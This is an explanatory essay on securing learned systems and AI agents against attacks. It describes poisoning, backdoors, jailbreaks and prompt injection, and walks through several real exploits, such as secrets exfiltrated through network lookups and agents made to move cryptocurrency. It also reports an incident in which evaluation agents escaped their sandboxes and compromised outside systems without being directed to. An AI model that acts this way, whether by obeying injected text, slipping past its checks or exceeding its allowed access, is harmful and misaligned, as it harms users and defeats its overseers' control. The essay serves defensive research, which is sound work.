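# Research and Development for Defending AI Systems Against New Attacks

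## How learned systems are attacked, and what research and development means here

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots are learned systems. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people attack such systems and how to protect them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the first attacks through training data to 2006, against software that recognises computer worms. Similar attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

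A programmer can keep junk out of an inbox by writing a rule that moves any message from a listed address to the junk folder. If the rule misfires, the programmer finds the line and corrects it. The maker of a learned filter instead collects many messages that people have labeled as junk or not junk, then runs a training procedure that adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called parameters, until its classifications match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it is hard to work out from the parameters. Anyone who can influence the training examples, or find a message that the filter misclassifies, can attack the filter even if its code contains no mistake.

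One example is an email assistant that runs on a language model, a learned system trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text. The assistant summarises incoming mail, searches the mailbox, drafts replies and sends them on request. It is an agent because software connects the model to tools that turn its output into actions.

### Attacks along the life of an email assistant

The most widely cited classes of attack appear in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. This is still the latest final edition. NIST released a draft of a newer edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents, adds an index of them, and is open for comment until 18 December.

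Developing the assistant begins with collecting data. Language models improve with more training text, so developers gather it from across the public web, mostly from writers they don't know. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what the model learns. For example, some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and users download the content themselves. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Later stages of training are also exposed, since developers often pay many people to write or rate answers, and some of them could be hostile.

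A backdoor is hidden behaviour, often planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The email assistant might work normally for months, then drop all its restrictions when a message contains one odd phrase. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor, because the testers do not know the phrase.

The company that sells the assistant probably adapted a model that another firm trained, along with datasets, plug-ins and software libraries. Tampering with the supply chain means altering one of these components before it reaches the people who build on it. For example, an attacker could offer a free model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found that such a backdoor can persist through further training, even safety training.

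Once the system is in use, an attacker can manipulate its inputs instead of its training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack evasion. A fraudster might change a few words in a phishing message until the assistant's junk filter lets it through. The best-known cases involve images, such as stop signs that a vision system took for speed limit signs.

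Extraction attacks steal information by querying a system. Model extraction targets the model itself. A competitor could send the assistant many queries and use the replies to build a substitute. Vassilev and colleagues report that this cannot produce an exact copy, though a model that performs similarly may be enough for the attacker. Training-data extraction targets the data the model learned from. Someone might type the opening words of a text about a private person and receive a completion with that person's real telephone number. Attackers may also want the instructions a company gives its assistant. In one experiment, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and dataset.

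A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if the assistant refuses to write a convincing letter from a bank that does not exist, a user might repeat the request in a rare language or in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. This can work when the model's general training covered the language or encoding but its safety training did not. Other jailbreaks exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by telling it to begin every answer with an expression of agreement. An attacker who can train the model further can remove the refusals more directly through that training.

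In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them. This is possible because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. For example, a stranger could send a message whose invisible text tells the user's assistant to forward certain mail to an outside address. The text could also tell the assistant to send the same message to all of the user's contacts, whose assistants would do the same, spreading the injection as a worm. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack *indirect* prompt injection, and use "prompt injection" alone for a wider group that includes some attacks by users. The narrower meaning is more useful for defence because it separates attacks in which the user is usually the victim from jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

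### Describing an attacker

An attack vector is a route by which an attacker can influence, steal from or disable a system. The email assistant can be attacked through the web pages in its training data, the model its maker downloaded, the box where the user types, and every message that arrives. A defence that closes one of these routes may leave the others open, so any claim that a system is secure needs a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, control over the system and resources.

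Vassilev and colleagues supply a vocabulary for most of this. Attackers may want to make a system unavailable, to make it perform wrongly, to obtain private information, or to get round the restrictions on its use. The last aim applies especially to systems that generate text or images. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box" attacks, where the attacker knows little and can only use it as a customer would. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers adopt them to see how a defence holds up in the worst case. What the attacker must control differs from class to class:

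| Attack | What the attacker must control | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Wrong or useless output |
| Backdoor | Part of the training data and, later, an input with the trigger; or the model's parameters | A chosen behaviour on cue |
| Supply-chain tampering | A model, dataset or library that others build on | Often a backdoor in many products at once |
| Adversarial example | The input that the model judges | A wrong verdict |
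| Extraction | Only the ability to send queries | Confidential information |
| Jailbreak | Only the ability to send queries | Output that the developer restricts |
| Prompt injection | A message, page or document that the model will read | Stolen data, actions against the user, or loss of service |

For the email assistant the last row is the most worrying, since anybody who knows the user's address can meet the condition.

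Attackers can combine different classes of attack. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by whether they run from data to model, model to data, data to data, or model to model, and collects evidence that one attack can help another. Poisoning can make it easier to find out whether a given record was in the training data, and a stolen copy of a model helps an attacker craft adversarial examples. In one study, however, a backdoor made a later theft of the model less effective.

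The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which it achieves its goal. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester gives the email assistant 20 tasks and tries five hidden instructions in each, and 20 of the 100 attempts succeed. If there is one success in every task, the rate is 20% by attempt but 100% by scenario. If all the successes fall in four tasks, both rates are 20%. An attacker who can keep trying cares more about the rate by scenario.

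### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

In all the attacks described so far, someone deliberately targets a learned system. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use intention to separate AI security from AI safety. They define security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and safety as its ability to avoid causing unintended harm. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that the receiver will notice if noise has garbled the message. But an adversary who changes the message can compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The practical reason for treating safety and security separately is that a protection that works well against accidents may be worthless against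 an attacker.

If the email assistant misreads a request to tidy the inbox and deletes a year of correspondence, it has a safety problem. The same deletion is a security problem if the assistant was following instructions in a stranger's message, even though the user's loss is identical.

US agencies now make a similar distinction for AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's policies or controls, without direction from the operator or any adversary. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.) Actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, according to National Law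 Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident.

The border is less firm in practice. NIST's request for comments on agent security covered prompt injection, poisoning and backdoors, but also untampered models that do damage by pursuing the wrong objective, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). This makes some sense, because a limit on how many messages the assistant may delete in an hour helps whether a mistake or an attacker causes the deletions, though only an attacker will look for a way around the limit.

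AI-enabled attacks are a separate category, in which the attacker uses AI as a tool and the target may be any computer or person. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists recent cases. In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign, and used stolen credentials to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. In June investigators described a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious code against security products. Better passwords would have helped the victims in the February case, but research on protecting learned systems would have done little for them. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot and has it write phishing emails carries out both kinds of attack, because the jailbreak is an attack on a learned system and the phishing is an AI-enabled attack on people.

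### Research and development

The work of protecting learned systems divides into four activities: finding attacks, building defences, measuring both, and engineering defences into products.

People find attacks by hand and, increasingly, by machine. In one common arrangement, a language model writes candidate jailbreaks, the target model answers them, and another model judges whether the answers are harmful. The attacker doesn't need access to the internals of any of these models. A method called Crescendo starts with innocent questions and approaches the forbidden subject over several turns. Its inventors first did this by hand and then had a language model do it. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. Research is called attack research if its main result is a way to break AI systems, and defence research if its main result is a way to protect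 them, though a single paper may contain some of each. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

Defences fall into two families. A model-level defence relies on a model, or a classifier beside it, to recognise or resist an attack. Developers may train the assistant's model to give a stranger's message less authority than the user's request, or run a detector over incoming mail. A system-level defence uses ordinary software outside the model to limit the effects of the model's output. The designer could split the assistant in two, so that the model that reads strangers' mail has no permission to send mail. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that designers consider this approach because current defences do not stop every injection technique. Defences also have drawbacks. One method against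 jailbreaks runs several altered copies of each prompt through the model and combines the answers, which multiplies the computation and may make the answers worse.

Researchers need to measure whether any of this works. They have built shared sets of tests, including HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues found that results from different papers were routinely impossible to compare because their assumptions and methods differed. A good measurement also has to cover usefulness, because an assistant can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing to open any mail. It also has to include attempts to break the particular defence being tested, as well as known attacks.

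The development half of research and development is engineering. Engineers have to make a defence fast and efficient enough to run on every message, decide which actions need the user's confirmation, keep logs, and respond when an attack succeeds. Some of the methods are familiar from other software. For example, the publisher of a dataset can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, so that developers who download the dataset can check that nobody has altered it since. This simple check protects the email assistant only if its supplier carries it out.

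The claim at issue is that learned systems are open to attacks that ordinary software does not face, that new attacks are still being found, and that research and development must therefore supply the defences. On this view, the work is urgent because the field is young.

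## What is new about securing learned systems, and what is old

Securing learned systems may be a new problem in three senses. The technology may fail in ways that earlier technology did not. People may be using it for things they never used software for before. Or the discipline of protecting it may be too young to have agreed security assumptions, tests or standards. Anyone planning research needs to know which of these is true, because existing defences, carefully applied, may be enough for a new use, but a new kind of failure may require inventing new ones.

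Prompt injection is the strongest candidate for a new kind of failure, and most of the debate over what is new has been about it. The term dates from 2022, but the underlying mistake is much older.

### Three older flaws and their cures

In buffer overflows, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, an attacker supplies data and a computer runs part of it as instructions.

In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a stretch of memory that is too small to hold it. The surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the code that the processor should run next. Because computers keep code and data in the same memory, the attacker can make that address point to bytes in the input itself. The main structural fix lets an operating system mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. Attackers got around this by chaining together fragments of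 code that were already in memory. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, date the flaw to the 1970s and count roughly three decades of layered defences, the last of which was programming languages that rule out such memory errors. These languages have helped a great deal. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, after Google adopted Rust for new code.

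Cross-site scripting happens when a website shows one visitor's text to another and the second visitor's browser runs part of it as a program. The website can prevent this by encoding special characters so that the browser displays them as plain text. It can also send the browser a policy that limits where scripts may come from. But developers forget these defenses, and decades of inspection and testing did not get rid of the flaw. Google therefore replaced the risky browser functions with hardened ones and had its build tools reject code that used the old ones, as *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* describes. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, such measures nearly eliminated some common classes of defect across hundreds of Google applications.

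SQL injection is the flaw that people most often compare with prompt injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. The foundation OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, gives an example in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*: a program that looks up an account balance by customer name. A careless programmer builds the query by joining pieces of text, so that a customer called Tom produces this:

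`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

An attacker instead enters the name `tom' or '1'='1`, and the query now ends like this:

`WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

The database's parser, which works out the structure of a query, receives a single string with no record of which characters came from the programmer. It takes the quotation mark after "tom" as the end of the name and reads the rest as a second condition. Since 1 always equals 1, every row qualifies, and the attacker may see everybody's balance.

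A prepared statement prevents this by changing the order of events:

1. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name: `WHERE user_name = ?`.
2. The database parses the query. This settles its structure, which is a comparison of one column with one value.
3. The program sends the name separately.
4. The database runs the query with the name in the empty slot. Parsing is over, so a quotation mark in the name is only a character. The database looks for a customer whose name really is `tom' or '1'='1`.

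The PostgreSQL manual page *PREPARE* describes the same sequence for one widely used database. The method does not depend on recognising an attack, so it works whatever the attacker types. However, a placeholder cannot stand for the name of a table or column, because those names are part of the query's structure. OWASP advises programmers to choose them from a fixed list. OWASP also strongly discourages the older practice of neutralising special characters in the input, which cannot guarantee protection in every situation.

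Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, conclude from this history that "detection lost and structure won." But the flaws persist. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026). CISA blames organisational culture, since the technical remedies exist. Reducing these older flaws therefore depends more on adopting those remedies than on further research.

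### Why a prompt has no placeholder

The developer of an email assistant might want the same protection. The instruction would be "Summarise this message for the user", and the message would go in the slot.

The developer can put markers around the message, and this helps somewhat. But the model still processes the instruction and the message together. It converts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. At every layer it updates these vectors through a mechanism called attention, which adds up contributions from other positions in the text with varying weights. Pant and colleagues write the update at any position that affects a decision as a sum of two parts:

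new vector = (weighted contributions from trusted text) + (weighted contributions from untrusted text)

The model processes instructions and data in the same calculation, and its next word or action depends on both. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) notes that the model has no built-in distinction between executable instructions and passive data. Parsing a database query determines how the database will use a customer's name before the name arrives, but no comparable step determines how the model will use a message. Delimiters, role labels and written warnings are therefore useful but not a hard boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes.

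Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar. SQL has a formal grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language has none, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A better grammar would probably not be enough, because the assistant has to interpret the message, whereas the database only has to compare the customer's name with other names. A summary that the message could not influence would be useless. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that if a model acts on data, its output must reflect that data. Even a model that ignored every embedded order could copy a misleading example from a tool's documentation and send the tool the wrong values.

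The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure, when prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but the NCSC article argues that language models will remain confusable. It therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and perhaps not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. It also recommends that when a model processes text from some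 party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, the prevailing view among security researchers by July 2026 was that nobody can prevent prompt injection.

Some researchers are nevertheless trying to build the missing separation into models. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token, so that the same word has a different vector as data than as an instruction. *LLMON* (2026) wraps each instruction and each piece of data in a labelled block, and trains the model to carry out only the instructions named in an explicit call. On a benchmark with competing instructions, two small models scored close to zero when trained conventionally and above 83% when trained on the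 labelled blocks. That is a large improvement, but it is still less reliable than the separation that prepared statements provide in databases.

Pant and colleagues try to prove that no such training can be perfect. They consider an ideal observer who sees a vector inside the model and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

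½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of vectors lie. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the ideal observer is wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that a finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content. They conclude that a model of the usual design cannot guarantee that its decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it.

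The proof is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The overlap is obvious for the initial vectors, since words like "the" and "write" occur in both instructions and data. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap also exists deeper in the model, where decisions are formed, and cite successful attacks to make this plausible. The rotation in *ASIDE* removes the obvious overlap but does not force later layers to treat instructions and data differently. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee and does not show that attacks must succeed often. It does not apply to systems in which a program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

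### The case that the problems are old

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, starts from the exemption for outside programs. They propose that designers treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A phone can run an app without proof that the app is trustworthy, because the phone confines the app and checks its requests. If designers handle models in the same way, a model's failure to separate instructions from data need not cause a security failure.

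The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. It includes the operating system, a security policy that lists the permitted actions, and a reference monitor that checks each request against the policy. An email assistant could be designed with the model outside the TCB. When the model generated a request to send a message, ordinary software would check whether the policy allowed that recipient, regardless of what led to the request.

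The paper applies five principles to eleven real attacks on agents and finds that each involved a breach of at least two. Some of the principles go back to a classic 1975 article. The counts below come from the paper's summary, and its descriptions of individual cases include a few more breaches.

| Principle | What it requires | Example of a breach | Attacks (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | A coding agent could make any network port public, including one that exposed all its files | 6 |
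| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request, with no way round it | A chatbot decoded a script from an uploaded file, and the script ran in the user's browser and stole a login token | 3 |
| TCB tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the components that enforce security | A coding agent could edit its own list of commands that needed no approval | 2 |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive information cannot reach untrusted places, even indirectly | An assistant hid private data in a link, which carried it to the attacker when the user clicked | 11 |
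| Human weak link | The design allows for human error | A web page led an agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal, a trick that also works on people | 2 |

One of the cases involved ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. An attacker placed instructions in a document or web page, and when ChatGPT's Mac application processed that text, it saved the instructions to memory. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by requesting an invisible image whose web address contained the conversation text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies several old mistakes in this case. Text from a third party could change memory that the system trusted, which is a failure of tamper resistance. The application could contact any server, whether or not the user's request required it, which violates least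 privilege. Private information could also flow from the memory to an unknown destination.

In another case, instructions hidden in a code file directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from the developer's machine. The product required human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it exempted a common command for testing network connections. That command looks up the server's address before testing the connection. The agent put the secrets in the server name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker. The agent did not need unrestricted use of that command for every task, and nothing stopped secret data from leaving through it.

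In both cases the attacker deceived the model, but the theft also required an outbound channel that the designers had left open. Closing that channel would have stopped the theft without any improvement in the model. This is strong evidence that a lot of harm from prompt injection comes from ordinary design errors.

Critics reply that sufficiently capable models will find ways around whatever confines them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tests this against an incident that OpenAI described in 2026. OpenAI was running agents in internal evaluations, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents found that a shared service for downloading software could pass messages between sandboxes and make requests to the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, they then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. The paper attributes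 the incident to familiar security failures. The download service made requests that nobody checked, and its shared storage connected runs that OpenAI meant to isolate. That diagnosis is reasonable, but the incident also suggests that even a leading AI company finds it hard to apply the principles to every shared service.

All eleven cases are prompt injections against agents, and ten of the reports come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, which limits them as evidence. They show little about a vision system that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or a poisoned spam filter that lets a fraudulent message through. In such cases the harm is the wrong classification itself, so there may be no forbidden action for a reference monitor to block.

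### What the old principles leave open

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that nobody yet knows how to apply the principles fully to agents. One difficulty is writing the policy. The maker of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent has no fixed purpose until the user types a request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers manage their work, asks a browser agent to say in a comment on a numbered issue that the task is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. By this time the agent's context may also contain text from strangers. Clearing the context before working out the new policy would be safe, but the agent would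 lose track of the conversation.

It is also unclear who should write these policies. Most users are not security experts and could hardly write one for every request. A language model could do it, but then the trusted computing base (TCB) would again include a component that attackers can fool. If a model acting as the reference monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows. Translating a request into formal rules does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide what words like "sensitive" mean in each setting and check that the rules match the user's intent.

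Agents are also hard to secure because they often need to follow instructions they find while working. An agent learns to use a tool from its documentation, and an issue it is working on may refer to another that it should read. Web browsers have a similar problem when a page loads scripts from other sites, but they can identify which address a script comes from and restrict what it does. It is much harder for an agent to tell where an instruction came from, and the available ways of limiting the instruction's authority mostly depend on the model's training. A digital signature on documentation would help show who wrote it, but would not show that following it is safe.

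The remaining difficulty is controlling information flow, which is usually done by attaching labels such as "confidential" or "untrusted" to data and updating them as the data moves through a program. If a program adds two numbers, the result carries the labels of both. A language model mixes everything in its context, so at present the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of every input. If the email assistant has read one confidential message and one message from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards counts as both confidential and untrusted, and a strict policy would block nearly any reply. Researchers hope to reduce this "label explosion" by removing inputs one at a time and measuring how the model's actions change, or by tracing the influence of inputs through the model's internal workings.

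This weakens the argument from the eleven attacks. Secure information flow is the only principle they all breached, and the one nobody can yet apply precisely inside a model. Designers can enforce a cruder version at the edge of the system, for instance by letting the assistant contact only approved servers, but this makes the assistant somewhat less useful.

### Which kind of novelty survives

Prompt injection exploits an old problem, the confusion of instructions with data. It is new only in that the usual fix does not work for language models, because it depends on a structure that the attacker's data cannot change, which they do not provide.

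New uses of AI matter mainly when they break an assumption behind an old defence. Otherwise they mostly increase the harm that attacks can do. David C recalls that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and that attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites. David C warns of a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications. That would be a familiar problem on a larger scale. Agents that take on arbitrary tasks are a more serious change, because existing permission systems rely on the assumption that a program has a fixed purpose.

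The study of attacks on learned systems is about twenty years old and has produced thousands of papers, so the charge that it is immature needs some qualification. It also has standards, including one David C relies on from ETSI, a European standards body, that sets baseline security requirements for AI. But the field lacks a foundation for proofs. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, a provable defence generally rests on a security assumption, a statement about what the attacker cannot do. Cryptographers may assume that no attacker can factor very large numbers, and designers of operating systems assume that no attacker can tamper with the trusted computing base. For AI agents, they write, "it is unclear what the security assumption could be." *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers on agents still need formal models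 of what an adversary can do, which cryptographers already have, and theorems for combining proofs about single components into proofs about whole systems. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these researchers also lack a standard way to test defences against attackers who adapt to them.

Treating the model as untrusted supplies part of the missing assumption. If designers assume that the reference monitor works and that every action passes through it, they can prove that the agent will not do what the policy forbids, but they cannot yet prove that the policy forbids the right things.

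Much of the necessary work is therefore development, because engineers already know how to remove permissions an agent does not need, restrict the servers it can contact, and keep it from editing its own security settings. Research is more valuable where the old defences rely on something learned systems lack. For agents, this means finding ways to derive a policy from a user's request, check that policy, and track where instructions came from and what influenced an action. For systems where a wrong verdict is itself the harm, such as the vision system and the junk filter, controls outside the model help less, and researchers still have to make the model harder to fool.

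## The argument that novelty makes the research urgent

Some defences for learned systems still have to be invented, but that alone does not make the work urgent. Researchers could wait to see which attacks cause serious losses and then work on those. The argument against waiting has four premises:

1. Organisations give learned systems data and powers faster than anyone establishes ways to secure them.
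2. People keep finding new attack vectors, even on hardened systems.
3. Existing defences do not fully carry over to learned systems.
4. New defences take a long time to develop, and the designs that companies adopt in the meantime are costly to change.

Therefore, defence research should not wait for large losses.

The argument's conclusion is only about when the research should be done, so someone could accept it and still think that most of the money should go towards applying existing defences.

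### Premise 1: powers arrive before safeguards

The best evidence comes from coding agents, which can change files and run commands on a programmer's machine. Of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Seven projects release updates at least once a day, and one averaged a release every eight hours. The usual tools for checking software components cannot easily keep up, and a security review may be out of date before anyone acts on it.

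The speed matters because so many products share components. LiteLLM is a package that connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models. In March 2026, a malicious version was on PyPI, the public store of Python packages, for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. Some downloads were probably automatic, so the count is a better indication of how far such an attack can reach than of how many people it harmed.

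Companies are also giving agents direct access to money. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on users' accounts. The service has no built-in loss limits, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor. Users who want a limit must set one themselves on a subaccount.

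Practitioners seem to share the worry. In OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, "excessive agency" (giving a system too much power to act on its own) rose from sixth place to third.

All this makes the premise plausible for agents. It is less convincing for older learned systems such as spam filters, which companies have defended for many years. The premise also compares how quickly systems are adopted with how quickly safeguards follow, and the evidence on adoption is much better.

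### Premise 2: people keep finding new attacks

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, who reported most of the agent attacks discussed above, published one report a day on flaws in AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ten products or product families affected by the middle of the month, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The discoveries continued, and in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

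One of the July attacks was on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold Security found that the extension waits for a click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but never checks that a person made the click. Another extension can forge the click with six lines of code. If the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode, Claude then reads the data silently.

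This mistake is an ordinary one, since programmers have long had to check where a command comes from. It is serious because the assistant has access to the user's mail. Most of Rehberger's August reports likewise described what Willison calls classic prompt injection problems, found in one product after another. Researchers therefore publish attacks faster than they discover new kinds of attack, and the rate of publication also depends on how many people are looking.

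Automated red-teaming has a similar problem. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training agents on more injections left them easier to hijack, and that a larger set of attacks may contain the same one many times.

The part of the premise about hardened systems has better evidence. The code editor Cursor lets its agent run certain commands, such as `git branch`, without asking the user, because they are normally harmless. An attacker who tampered with the agent's environment could make those commands deliver malicious code. The list of safe commands was a security measure, but it let the commands the attack needed run without the user's approval. Attackers can also use new channels such as images and audio, and OWASP now counts instructions hidden in them as prompt injection.

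### Attacks in the wild

Flaws that only researchers exploit do little damage, so the case for urgency also depends on what attackers are doing. In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched the pages for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place, and then had people check the results. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

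At that rate the number would triple in a year. But Google gave no absolute figures, so the increase may have started from very few cases. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests about how an AI should summarise the page. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. Google found no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

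In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Scans of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them.

Only 13 of these injections sought confidential information. Nearly 8,900 tried to disrupt the model, mostly by telling it to produce nonsense. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing content, and about 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors. Website operators themselves had placed about four fifths of the injections. Much of this activity is therefore a dispute between websites and the companies that scrape them, and it isn't confined to small sites. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*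 (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company had used these prompts to combat abuse.

Most injections on web pages also fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models that were asked to summarise pages. At worst, smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions 8% of the time. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

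Both studies searched public pages for known phrases, so they would miss an injection in unusual wording and could not detect one that an attacker emailed to a chosen victim. For the email assistant, targeted emails matter more than unusual wording.

A few attacks have caused real losses. In 2026 an attacker posted a Morse code message on X that led two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency out of a wallet, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two more campaigns that the security company Zscaler found, in which web pages contained instructions for agents to make payments.

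Other reports from security companies are useful mainly as leads, because these companies sell protection against the attacks they count. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Forcepoint found a web page with complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment, but that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminals advertising injection tools on closed forums, which shows that the sellers expect customers but not that the tools work.

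By late 2026, attackers were experimenting with prompt injection and had had some successes, but the available evidence did not yet show widespread criminal use.

### Premise 3: existing defences only partly carry over

Existing defences fall short for agents because, as already noted, a prompt has no equivalent of a prepared statement and an agent has no fixed purpose from which to write its permissions. But the premise is only that these defences do not *fully* carry over, and the amount of new research needed depends partly on how much they fail to cover.

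*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) suggests that the gap is smaller than the research literature implies. It reviews attacks that others had described as real, mostly from a catalogue kept by MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who would want to do so to cause harm. The paper pairs the cases with mitigations that could have reduced the risk without making the model harder to fool. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), raise the related problem that researchers often study a model in isolation, whereas companies use it as one part of a larger system.

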